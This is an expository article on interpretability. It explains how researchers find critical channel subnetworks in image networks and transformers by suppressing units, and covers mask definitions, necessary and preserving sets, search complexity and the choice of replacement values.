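# Critical channel subnetworks: finding the parts of a neural network whose suppression ruins its performance

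## Channels, masks and the idea of testing a network by removing parts

A critical subnetwork is a set of parts of a trained neural network whose removal makes the network much worse at its task. In a network that recognises images, the parts are usually channels, the intermediate pictures that the network computes between the input pixels and its answer. A critical set usually includes channels from several layers, and it can be a very small share of the network.

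Researchers look for such sets mainly to explain networks that already exist. Training sets millions of numbers inside a network, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network labels a certain photograph "cat". Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, separate passive methods, which take a finished network as it is, from active methods, which change its design or training to make it easier to understand. Removing parts of a finished network and measuring the damage is a passive method. It is also easy to try, since it only requires switching off some channels, running the test images again and comparing the scores. It is harder to choose the channels and to work out what a drop in score means.

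### Filters, channels and activations

VGG-16 is a good network for learning the vocabulary because it is a plain stack of layers and much of the work on critical channels uses it. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The image passes through the 16 layers that give the network its number, first 13 convolutional layers and then three fully connected layers, the last of which gives one score per category.

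A convolutional layer is a collection of filters, small blocks of weights (numbers that training adjusts) that move across the grids from the layer below. At each position, a filter multiplies the values underneath by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Each filter in VGG-16 covers 3 by 3 positions in every grid of the layer below. A filter in the first layer therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, and one in the last convolutional layer has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608.

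One filter, moved over all positions, produces one new grid. That grid is a feature map, or channel, and each number in it is an activation. If $a_c(i,j)$ is the value of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ in one layer, then channel $k$ in the next layer is

$$a'_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\, a_c(i+u,\, j+v)\Big)$$

where $u$ and $v$ run over −1, 0 and 1. The outer function, which turns every negative result into zero and leaves positive results alone, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without some such bend between them, a pile of layers would do no more than a single linear layer could. ReLU also makes zero an ordinary value for an activation. A channel can be zero at every position for one image and lively for the next; on the first image it is a dead unit, and switching it off there changes nothing.

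VGG-16 shrinks the grids after its second, fourth, seventh, tenth and thirteenth convolutional layers by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 patch, a step called max-pooling. The channels get smaller and more numerous deeper in the network.

| Convolutional layers | Channels per layer | Channels in the group | Size of one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 64 | 128 | 224 × 224 |
| 3–4 | 128 | 256 | 112 × 112 |
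| 5–7 | 256 | 768 | 56 × 56 |
| 8–10 | 512 | 1,536 | 28 × 28 |
| 11–13 | 512 | 1,536 | 14 × 14 |
| All 13 | | 4,224 | |

The widths of the convolutional layers add up to 4,224 channels. This count leaves out the outputs of the fully connected layers, which Simonyan and Zisserman also call channels. Nearly three quarters of the channels are in the last six convolutional layers, so a random draw from the whole network will consist mostly of late channels. For a fair comparison, a random set must have the same number of channels from each layer as the chosen set.

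Channels are a convenient unit to remove. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights and biases, far too many to test one at a time, and removing a whole layer leaves later layers without usable input. Each channel is produced by a single filter, so a researcher can switch it on or off as a whole.

### The counterparts in a transformer

Large language models have no feature maps in this sense. Most are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then does two things. Attention moves information between positions in the text. After it comes a feed-forward network, also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately:

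$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In the original model, $x$ has 512 entries, the bracket has 2,048 and the result has 512 again. Each of the 2,048 inner values is the activation of one MLP neuron. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the formula describes two convolutions of kernel size 1, meaning that each filter covers a single position. An MLP neuron is therefore much like a channel whose grid is the row of positions in the text. Its filter covers all 512 entries of the vector at one position. Switching the neuron off removes its row of $W_2$ from the sum at every position in the text.

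The other part that researchers remove is the hidden dimension. Attention and MLP add their results to the vector they work on instead of replacing it. This is called a residual connection, and according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), one reason for it is that the original input could otherwise get lost in a deep stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Its entries are the hidden dimensions, which number in the hundreds in small models and the tens of thousands in large ones. The number stays the same from the first layer to the last. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

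ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, so individual neurons are real units of the network's computation. Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream, by contrast, has no "privileged basis", because one could rotate all the matrices that connect to it, mixing its dimensions, without changing the model's behaviour. Their argument is for a simplified transformer that ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real models. Even so, it means that the basic design gives no reason to expect one hidden dimension to matter more than another, and that any such difference comes from training. A hidden dimension also runs through the whole depth of the model, so zeroing it everywhere affects every layer at once.

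"Unit" will serve below as the general word for whatever a researcher switches off, whether channel, neuron or hidden dimension.

### Writing a removal down as a mask

Let $f(x)$ be the output of the intact network for an input $x$. Number the channels from 1 to $N$, with $N$ = 4,224 for VGG-16, and let $m$ be a list of $N$ zeros and ones. Then $f(x; m)$ is the network's output when we multiply each channel $k$ by $m_k$ before passing it to the next layer. If $m_k$ is zero, the channel's whole feature map becomes zero. If every entry of $m$ is one, $f(x; m)$ equals $f(x)$.

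Replacing a unit's output in this way is called suppression, or ablation. It happens while the network processes the input, and it leaves the weights of all the other filters unchanged. Activations in later layers may well change, however, because every later layer now computes from altered inputs. In VGG-16, a researcher can get the same effect by setting a filter's weights and bias to zero, because the filter then outputs only zeros, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

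A mask also picks out a set of channels, or subnetwork, that can be tested in two ways. The first test sets the mask to zero on those channels and one everywhere else, to measure how well the network performs without them. The second swaps the zeros and ones, to measure how well the subnetwork performs alone. Removing a subnetwork that performs well alone does not necessarily do great harm to the network.

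Testing the channels of VGG-16 one at a time takes 4,224 masks, and testing all pairs takes about 8.9 million. There are $2^{4224}$ possible masks, a number with 1,272 digits, so it is impossible to find the most damaging set by trying them all. Every method in this field therefore approximates the search. Some score channels individually. Others let the entries of $m$ take values between or beyond zero and one so that ordinary training techniques can adjust them, as a 2018 method does with learned gates.

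### Measuring how much worse the network gets

The performance drop is the intact network's performance minus its performance under the mask. Studies define performance differently, and five terms recur.

- Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network's highest-scoring answer is correct (top-1); top-5 accuracy asks only that the correct category be among the five highest.
- A logit is the raw score for one possible answer; the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
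- Cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, measures how badly the probabilities $q$ fit a target $p$, which may be the correct label or the intact network's own prediction.
- KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, is the cross-entropy minus the lowest value it could have for that $p$, so it is zero exactly when the two sets of probabilities agree.
- Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is $e$ raised to the average cross-entropy per token of real text; a model that spreads its bets evenly over 20 tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 20.

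Higher cross-entropy, KL divergence or perplexity means worse performance, so a "drop" in performance on these measures appears as an increase in their value.

The choice of measure matters because one measure can show a change that another misses. Suppose the intact network gives three categories the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppression changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The top answer is the same, so accuracy does not drop, but the KL divergence is about 0.085 (with natural logarithms), which indicates a small change. Accuracy also stops being informative when it nears the level of blind guessing, which is 0.1% for 1,000 equally common categories, because further suppression cannot lower it much.

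### From brain lesions and pruning to critical channels

The reasoning is much older than neural networks. The French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed which abilities they lost. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, animals lost coordination and balance when he removed the cerebellum. His instruments were too crude for fine lesions, and he concluded that cognitive functions are spread over the whole cerebrum. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke later linked specific impairments to local brain damage in patients. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who had lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) write in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*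 that the strength of such studies is that they causally link damage to a deficit. They also list reasons for caution: the patient may have had other impairments beforehand, the brain adapts after an injury, and different neural systems can produce the same behaviour. The first two problems don't arise in a neural network, because the experimenter can test the intact version on the same inputs and the weights don't adapt without retraining. The third remains, since a network may also have several ways to reach the same answer.

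Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) made the borrowing explicit in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, then disabled units one by one. The intact network classified 94.6% of the test digits correctly. Disabling the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by only 1.4. Disabling two units together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, which is a good reason to look for important sets of units as well as important single units.

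The other ancestor is pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting parts it can work without. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They gave each unit a coefficient that is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it has no influence, so the coefficients act as a mask. Because a full pass through the training data for every unit took a lot of computation, they estimated relevance from the slope of the error as the coefficient moves away from 1. One of their test networks had two hidden units, one handling a rule that covered 15 of 16 possible inputs and the other handling the single exception. The estimated relevance, averaged over 100 runs, was 1.49 for the first and 0.17 for the second. When they used squared error instead, the order flipped and the unit for the exception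 looked slightly more relevant.

In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied a similar idea to single parameters, using a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 parameters. They defined a parameter's saliency as the change in error caused by deleting it, estimated this from second derivatives, and deleted the least salient parameters first. With retraining, they could remove about 60% of the parameters and keep performance almost the same. They assumed that the change in error from deleting several parameters was the sum of the changes from deleting each one alone. This held for roughly the first 800 deletions and then became inaccurate, partly because the deleted parameters interacted.

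Pruning ranks a network's parts to find the least important ones, while the search for critical subnetworks looks for the most important. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018), which was inspired by pruning, describes critical channels as those which, if set to zero, would make test performance "deteriorate severely". The parts that remain after pruning are not necessarily critical in this sense. Successful pruning shows only that they are sufficient, often after retraining to restore performance. A different set of parts might also have been sufficient, in which case the network could lose much of the first set and still perform well.

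## What makes a set of channels critical

To call a set of channels critical, a researcher has to say how much worse the network must get without it, and on which inputs. Write $P$ for the intact network's performance on the chosen inputs and $P_{-S}$ for its performance on them with the set $S$ suppressed. The performance drop of the set is then

$$D(S) = P - P_{-S}$$

and $S$ is critical if $D(S) > \tau$, where the researcher fixes the threshold $\tau$ beforehand. A critical set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is critical. A network can have several minimal critical sets of different sizes, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest one.

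A sensible threshold depends on how far performance can fall. On a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of yes and no examples, guessing scores 50%, so a perfect network that loses 50 percentage points does no better than guessing. With 1,000 categories, a network that loses 50 points may still do far better than guessing. The drop also depends on the value that replaces a channel's output, which is zero throughout this section.

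### A network with three channels

Three channels are enough to show why sets need a definition of their own. Suppose a network has to decide whether an image contains a certain object. Each of its channels $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ is a single number, 1 when the object is present and 0 otherwise. The network answers "present" if

$$\min(1,\; c_1 + c_2) + c_3 \;\geq\; 1.5.$$

Channels $c_1$ and $c_2$ are duplicates, because the minimum is 1 with either or both of them. No other channel can replace $c_3$. A ReLU network can compute this rule, since $\min(1, t)$ equals $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - t)$.

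With all channels working, the sum on the left is 2 for images with the object and 0 for the rest, and the network classifies every image correctly. If suppression lowers the sum for images with the object to 1 or 0, the network outputs "absent" for every image and is correct on half of a balanced test set.

| Suppressed channels | Sum when the object is present | Accuracy | $D(S)$ in points |
|---|---|---|---|
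| none | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| $c_1$ | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| $c_2$ | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| $c_3$ | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| $c_1, c_2$ | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| $c_1, c_3$ | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| $c_2, c_3$ | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| $c_1, c_2, c_3$ | 0 | 50% | 50 |

With a threshold of 25 points, five sets are critical, and the minimal ones are $\{c_3\}$ and $\{c_1, c_2\}$. A researcher who tests one channel at a time will find $c_3$ but give $c_1$ and $c_2$ a score of zero, the same as a disconnected channel. Some ranking methods, such as those based on Shapley values, try to avoid this by averaging a channel's effect over many masks.

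Real networks contain near-duplicates too. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They then looked for a small set of channels that would keep the network's prediction for a picture of a deer, and found two sets that did so about equally well. One set included a channel that detected the deer's head. The other included a different channel that detected the same head. (Real models can also compensate, meaning that the remaining units change their activity after a suppression. Nothing of the kind happens in the three-channel network, where $c_2$ stays at 1 whether or not $c_1$ is there.)

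### Necessary, sufficient or merely informative

Researchers have used "critical" and similar words for at least four properties, which differ in the three-channel network. Suppressing any one channel in a set may be enough to ruin the network's performance, or it may take suppressing all of them together. The set may be a preserving subnetwork, meaning that the network still works when only this set is left. Or its activations may be informative about the answer, whether or not removing the set harms performance.

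To define the third property exactly, let $\bar{K}$ be all the channels outside a set $K$. Then $K$ is preserving if $D(\bar{K}) \leq \tau$. With the same threshold as before, $K$ is preserving exactly when $\bar{K}$ is not critical. In the example, the minimal preserving sets are $\{c_1, c_3\}$ and $\{c_2, c_3\}$.

| Set | Each channel critical alone | Critical as a set | Preserving | Informative |
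|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{c_1\}$ | no | no | no | yes |
| $\{c_3\}$ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| $\{c_1, c_2\}$ | no | yes | no | yes |
| $\{c_1, c_3\}$ | no | yes | yes | yes |

The last column is "yes" everywhere, which makes it a poor guide to the others. Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, nevertheless define critical neurons by information. They treat activations as random variables, because the values change from input to input. Let $Z_l^{S}$ be the activations of the neurons $S$ in layer $l$, and let the mutual information $I(A; B)$ be the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. The definition starts from the output neuron for the predicted class and works backwards through the network. In each layer it picks

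$$S_l = \underset{S \subseteq \mathcal{N}_l,\; S \in \mathcal{C}}{\arg\max}\; I\big(Z_l^{S};\; Z_{l+1}^{S_{l+1}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_l$ contains all neurons of the layer and $\mathcal{C}$ restricts the choice, for instance to sets below a certain size. The critical neurons of a layer are thus the ones whose activations best predict those of the critical neurons one layer further on.

On balanced data, the three-channel network's answer carries one bit, and each of the seven non-empty sets of channels supplies the whole bit. They therefore all tie for the maximum, including $\{c_1\}$, which the network can lose without any effect. A definition based only on activations cannot break the tie, because the three channels always have the same activation. The next step of the computation uses $c_3$ differently from the other two channels, which one can see only by suppressing it or reading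 the formula.

Vu and colleagues settle ties by taking the smallest set in a layer that, once known, makes the rest of the layer uninformative about the target. This set, called a Markov blanket, is unique under mild conditions on the distribution of the activations, which they assume hold. Exact duplicates violate these conditions, so in the example each channel alone is a Markov blanket. Close duplicates are a practical problem because the statistical procedure behind NeuCEPT has difficulty choosing between highly correlated neurons. The usual remedy is to group similar neurons and keep one representative per group. That makes sense for predicting the output, but it would leave out a necessary member of a critical set, because suppressing $c_1$ without $c_2$ does nothing.

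NeuCEPT looks for informative neurons in order to tell apart the different routes by which a network reaches the same answer. In Inception-v3, a large image classifier, it picked out a neuron that is active for one group of goldfish pictures and inactive for another. The pictures in one group show a single fish, and those in the other show a shoal. This doesn't mean that the classifier would fail on either group without the neuron. Vu and colleagues also ran what they call an ablation test, in which they added noise to the other neurons and shielded the chosen ones from most of it. If accuracy stays high under this treatment, the chosen neurons come close to being a preserving set, but the test cannot show that the network needs them.

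Selectivity is even weaker evidence. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a gnostic neuron, also called a grandmother or concept neuron, as one whose activation reaches a cut-off on every input in one list and stays below it on every input in another. With a cut-off of 1, all three channels in the example are gnostic neurons for the object.

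### How critical and preserving sets are related

In the example, every critical set shares at least one channel with every preserving set. The set $\{c_3\}$ lies inside both minimal preserving sets, while $\{c_1, c_2\}$ shares $c_1$ with one of them and $c_2$ with the other. To see why, suppose a critical set $S$ and a preserving set $K$ had no channel in common. Suppressing everything outside $K$ would then suppress all of $S$. Since suppressing $S$ alone ruins the network, suppressing $S$ and more should ruin it too. But $K$ is preserving, so the network still works. The two sets must therefore overlap.

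The argument needs one assumption, monotonicity, which means that suppressing more channels never reduces the damage: if $S$ is part of a larger set $T$, then $D(S) \leq D(T)$. The converse, that $S$ is critical if it shares a channel with every preserving set, does not need this assumption. If $S$ were not critical, the channels outside $S$ would form a preserving set that shares no channel with $S$.

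Monotonicity can fail in a very small network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x, \qquad 0 \leq x \leq 1,$$

with one unit $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ for each term. The first two terms cancel, so the output is $x$. Suppressing $v_1$ turns the output into 0, and suppressing $v_2$ turns it into $2x$. Suppressing both restores $x$. If anything other than $x$ counts as failure, $\{v_1\}$ is critical and the larger set $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. Meanwhile $v_3$ preserves the output by itself, so here is a critical set that misses a preserving set altogether.

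Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity does hold under a much stricter test. The remaining set must reproduce the output across a continuous range of inputs, whatever values the other units could take over that range or a wider one, provided that those values can occur in any combination. Ordinary suppression to zero does not guarantee monotonicity, but researchers can check whether enlarging a particular critical set undoes the damage. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* for sets of weights whose removal makes the language model GPT-2 lose certain facts. Adding a few more weights to a set did not bring the facts back to any significant degree.

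Where monotonicity holds, each kind of set can help to find the other. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set that shares a channel with every critical set is a smallest preserving set, and vice versa. In the example, the critical sets $\{c_3\}$ and $\{c_1, c_2\}$ are enough to prove that every preserving set has at least two channels. On small image networks, they collected critical sets of up to three units and computed the smallest set that shared a unit with each of them. No preserving set they found was smaller than this set, and some were the same size.

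Adolfi and colleagues call a preserving set of neurons a sufficient circuit, and a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit a necessary circuit. By this definition, $\{c_1, c_2\}$ is necessary. A diagram caption in the same paper instead describes necessary circuits as the units common to all minimal sufficient circuits. Only $c_3$ fits that description, which would leave out the duplicates $c_1$ and $c_2$. The formal definition better fits a test that suppresses channels together.

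### Ruling out trivial answers

Some sets of channels meet the definition of critical but are uninformative. Suppressing all 64 channels in the first layer of VGG-16 sends only zeros to the second layer, so the network gives the same answer for every image. Its accuracy on 1,000 equally common categories is then exactly 0.1%. The 64 channels are therefore a critical set, but this shows only that information has to pass through the first layer. Suppressing all the channels in any other convolutional layer would have the same effect, because VGG-16 has no path around a layer. (In a transformer, residual connections provide such a path, so later layers still receive the input when all the MLP neurons of one layer are suppressed.)

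The natural remedy is to require a small set, but the share of each layer that a set takes up is a more informative measure of size than its share of the whole network. The 64 channels are only 1.5% of the network's 4,224, but they are 100% of their layer. Reporting only the first figure would make an entire layer look like an unusually small critical set.

A random control with the same number of channels from each layer also shows when a set does damage only because it removes a whole layer. If the chosen set is all 64 channels of a layer, the control is the same set and does exactly as much damage. Measuring the drop on images not used in the search is also fairer, because a set chosen for the damage it did on certain images will usually look worse than random on those images, partly by luck.

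A small set of channels whose suppression does more damage than suppressing a random set may still damage everything at once. Such a set may be well worth knowing about, but it isn't evidence that its channels are responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recognising dogs. That claim requires a large drop in performance on recognising dogs and only a small drop on a set of control tasks, such as recognising other things.

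Bayazit and colleagues built all of this into their search. They trained a mask to make GPT-2 uncertain about a small group of target facts, such as that a café is a restaurant, while keeping its predictions on other facts and ordinary text unchanged and removing as few weights as possible. They then dropped parts of the objective to see what each one did. The table gives averages for the smallest GPT-2 model, and the shares are fractions of the weights the mask could remove.

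| Search objective | Weights removed | Rise in perplexity, target facts | Rise, other facts | Rise, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.4% | 378.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Without protection for other facts | 0.2% | 21,141.1 | 1,697.5 | 0.2 |
| Without protection for ordinary text | 0.8% | 259.8 | 9.0 | 25.9 |

Without protection for other facts, the search returned a set a seventh as large that did over fifty times as much damage to the target facts. With this set suppressed, the model could no longer recall facts in general reliably, yet the set would have ranked as the better result by size and performance drop alone.

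The random control is also needed, but it does not replace the test for specific damage. In a larger experiment with seven groups of facts from WordNet, a dictionary database, Bayazit and colleagues removed whole neurons, the nearest counterpart to removing channels. Perplexity on the target facts rose by 715.9 from an average of 162.4, compared with a rise of only 23.8 when they removed the same number of random neurons. But removing the chosen neurons also raised perplexity on the other facts by 22.2, compared with 8.3 for the random ones. When the search could remove individual weights instead, perplexity rose by 590.9 on the target facts and fell by 0.2 on the others. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that single neurons are used for several groups of facts at once. If the same is true of channels, removing a small set of them may do far more damage than removing a random set, even if the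 chosen set is not specific to one behaviour.

A set of channels should be called critical to a behaviour only if it makes up a small share of the layers it comes from. Suppressing it must also do much more damage than suppressing matched random sets, and must mainly harm that behaviour.

### The cost of an exact search

VGG-16 has $2^{4224}$ possible masks, too many to test, and limiting the size of the set makes an exhaustive search practical only for very small sets. If one mask takes a second to test, testing each channel alone takes 70 minutes, and testing every pair takes 103 days. There are about 12.6 billion sets of three channels, which would take nearly 400 years. Sets of five would take some 350 million years.

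Adolfi and colleagues prove that an algorithm needing far fewer tests is unlikely to exist in general. One of the problems they study closely resembles the search for a small critical set: given a network, one input and a number $u$, find at most $u$ neurons whose suppression changes the output. A single run of the network is enough to check a proposed answer, but finding one is NP-complete. An algorithm that always succeeded in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, would also solve many other famous problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm.

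The problem stays hard, in a related technical sense, even for shallow networks with few inputs and outputs, small weights and a small $u$. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it even approximately, in the sense of guaranteeing a set with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one.

Preserving sets are no easier to find. Finding a minimal sufficient circuit of limited size for one input is NP-complete. If the circuit must agree with the network on every possible input, the problem is in a class believed to be harder still, where even checking a proposed answer may be intractable. (Without the size limit, the complexity of finding a minimal circuit is an open question.) *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty to minimality and notes that identifying individually unimportant components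 is a more relaxed task. That task cannot replace the search for critical sets, however, because $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both individually unimportant.

These are worst-case results for multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units, so trained image classifiers could still have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it.

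A weaker kind of set can be found quickly. If the channels of VGG-16 are suppressed one after another, in any order, until none is left, the network must stop working at some point. A search can find such a point in about 13 tests by repeatedly halving the interval. This yields a preserving set in which at least one channel is indispensable, though the rest may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set quasi-minimal.

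A greedy search is more thorough. It tests each channel once and removes it permanently if the network still works without it, which takes 4,224 tests for VGG-16. Hadad and colleagues prove that the remaining set is minimal if monotonicity holds. The search can also find critical sets by starting with every channel suppressed and restoring each one that leaves the network broken. In the three-channel network, the result depends on the order. Restoring $c_1$ and $c_2$ first leaves $\{c_3\}$ suppressed, and restoring $c_3$ first leaves $\{c_1, c_2\}$ suppressed. Both sets are minimal, but only $\{c_3\}$ is the smallest possible.

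The sets a greedy search finds may also fail on inputs it didn't test. Hadad and colleagues ran one on the filters of a small network for CIFAR-10 and obtained preserving sets with 16.5 filters on average, in about a quarter of a second each. Only 46.5% of these sets kept the output nearly unchanged for every slight alteration of the images. When they proved this property at every step of the search, all the sets had it, but the average size rose to 19.2 filters and each search took about 50 minutes.

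Larger searches use training instead of a fixed order, so the set they find depends partly on chance. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated their search for the same facts with different random seeds, the resulting sets of weights shared only 3–4% of their combined members. For sets of neurons, the overlap was 34–44%. Finding one set is therefore no reason to think it is the only one.

Adolfi and colleagues show that one can determine exactly whether any combination of channels from a short list breaks the network, and that this takes a manageable amount of time however large the rest of the network is. Twelve candidate channels have 4,096 combinations, which take a little over an hour to check at one second each. Checking the combinations of twenty candidates at the same rate takes twelve days.

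## What suppression does to the rest of the network

So far, suppressing a channel has meant setting it to zero. Researchers also replace a channel with its average value, its value on another image, a noisy version of itself, or a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. A channel can look critical under one replacement and useless under another.

### What later layers receive

Let $h(x)$ be a channel's activation at one position for the input $x$, and let $r$ be the value that replaces it. Suppose that a unit in the next layer gives this activation the weight $w$. If the unit's sum before ReLU is $s(x)$ in the intact network, suppression turns it into

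$$s'(x) = s(x) + w\,\big(r - h(x)\big).$$

In VGG-16, each filter covers nine positions of the suppressed channel, so nine such changes add up. ReLU then acts on the new sum. If the sum was negative and stays negative, the unit still outputs zero and passes no change to the next layer. Otherwise the unit's output changes, and the next layer applies its usual weights to altered inputs. A unit that was dead on this input can become active, which is a problem for methods based on pruning.

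To see what the choice of $r$ does, write $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the mean over a set of inputs and $\delta(x)$ is this input's deviation from it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split for attention heads, the parallel units in each transformer layer's attention step. Setting $r = 0$ removes both parts and changes the sum by $-w\mu - w\delta(x)$, while setting $r = \mu$ removes only the deviation and changes the sum by $-w\delta(x)$. The extra term $-w\mu$ is the same for every input, so zeroing a channel also has the same effect as changing the next unit's bias.

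### The replacement values

In the table, $X$ and $X'$ are independent random inputs from the same dataset, $f(x)$ is the intact network's output, and $f_r(x)$ is the output when $r$ replaces the channel.

| Replacement | Value of $r$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How does the network perform with the channel switched off completely? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[h(X')]$ | How much depends on the channel's variation between inputs? |
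| Resampled | $h(X')$ | What happens if the channel describes a different input? |
| Noise | $h(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$ | How precise does the activation have to be? |
| Counterfactual | $h(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an altered copy of $x$ | How much depends on the detail that the copy changes? |
| Optimal constant | $r^* = \arg\min_r \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_r(X), f(X))\big]$ | How well could the network do without information from the channel? |

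Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The loss $L$ measures how far the output has moved from the intact network's output, for instance by KL divergence. They call a replacement total if $r$ is statistically independent of the input $x$. Noise and counterfactual replacement are only partial, because $r$ still depends on $x$ and carries some information about it. Counterfactual replacement also requires someone to design altered inputs for each task. Swapping the names in a sentence is easy, but making a copy of a photograph that differs only in whether it contains a dog is much harder.

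According to Li and Janson, a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes the channel's information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. They give the example of a classifier with only two possible inputs, one from each of two categories, that depends on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each category a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original, certain answer would be $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong category, and the divergence is infinite.

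No total replacement has a lower average loss than the optimal constant. Let $g(r)$ be the average loss when the replacement is always $r$, and let $r^*$ be the constant that minimizes $g$. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, the average loss is an average of $g$ over the values drawn, which cannot be lower than $g(r^*)$. Since $r^*$ carries no more information about the input than zero or the mean does, Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond $g(r^*)$ to spoofing. They concede that some spoofing may remain even with $r^*$, because every possible value of a component may convey something to the rest of the network.

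There is no general formula for $r^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps. The mean is already the best constant if the output is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error, but networks are seldom linear. When several channels are suppressed, the best constant for each depends on which others are suppressed, so a greedy search would have to repeat the optimisation for every candidate set. Li and Janson consider this intractable, so they train the constants and the mask together.

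### A channel that never changes

A network with two channels is enough to show how zero can mislead. Channel $c$ equals 5 on every image. Channel $a$ is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. The next unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(a + c - 5)$$

and the network answers "present" if the result is above 0.5. Half of the images contain the object. In the intact network, $c$ and the bias of −5 cancel, so the unit outputs $a$ and every answer is correct.

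Zeroing $c$ leaves $\text{ReLU}(a - 5)$. The sum inside is −4 or −5, so the unit outputs 0 on every image and accuracy falls to 50%, even though $c$ carries no information about the image. Replacing $c$ with its mean changes nothing, because $c$ is always 5.

| Replacement | Accuracy with $c$ replaced | Accuracy with $a$ replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 100% | 50% |
| Resampled | 100% | 50% |
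| Noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 50% |

Setting either channel to zero gives the same score, although $a$ carries all the information and $c$ carries none. Using noise instead of zero does not distinguish them either, because the unit depends only on their sum.

Zeroing $c$ does lower performance, because the trained network fails without a value near 5 from that channel. But an engineer could delete $c$ and change the bias from −5 to 0 without lowering performance. So $\{c\}$ is a critical set under replacement by zero but not under replacement by the mean, and researchers have to state which one they used.

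### Is zero a neutral value?

The best argument for setting a suppressed channel to zero comes from the way ReLU networks represent images. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) argue that a positive activation means a feature is present in the input and zero means it is absent. If so, zeroing a channel gives later layers what they normally receive when the feature is absent. This argument suits channels that are often zero but fails for a channel like $c$, which is never zero on any image. Khakzar and colleagues also prove that a dead unit has a Shapley value of zero, but the proof takes zero as the baseline, so it can't show that zero is the right baseline.

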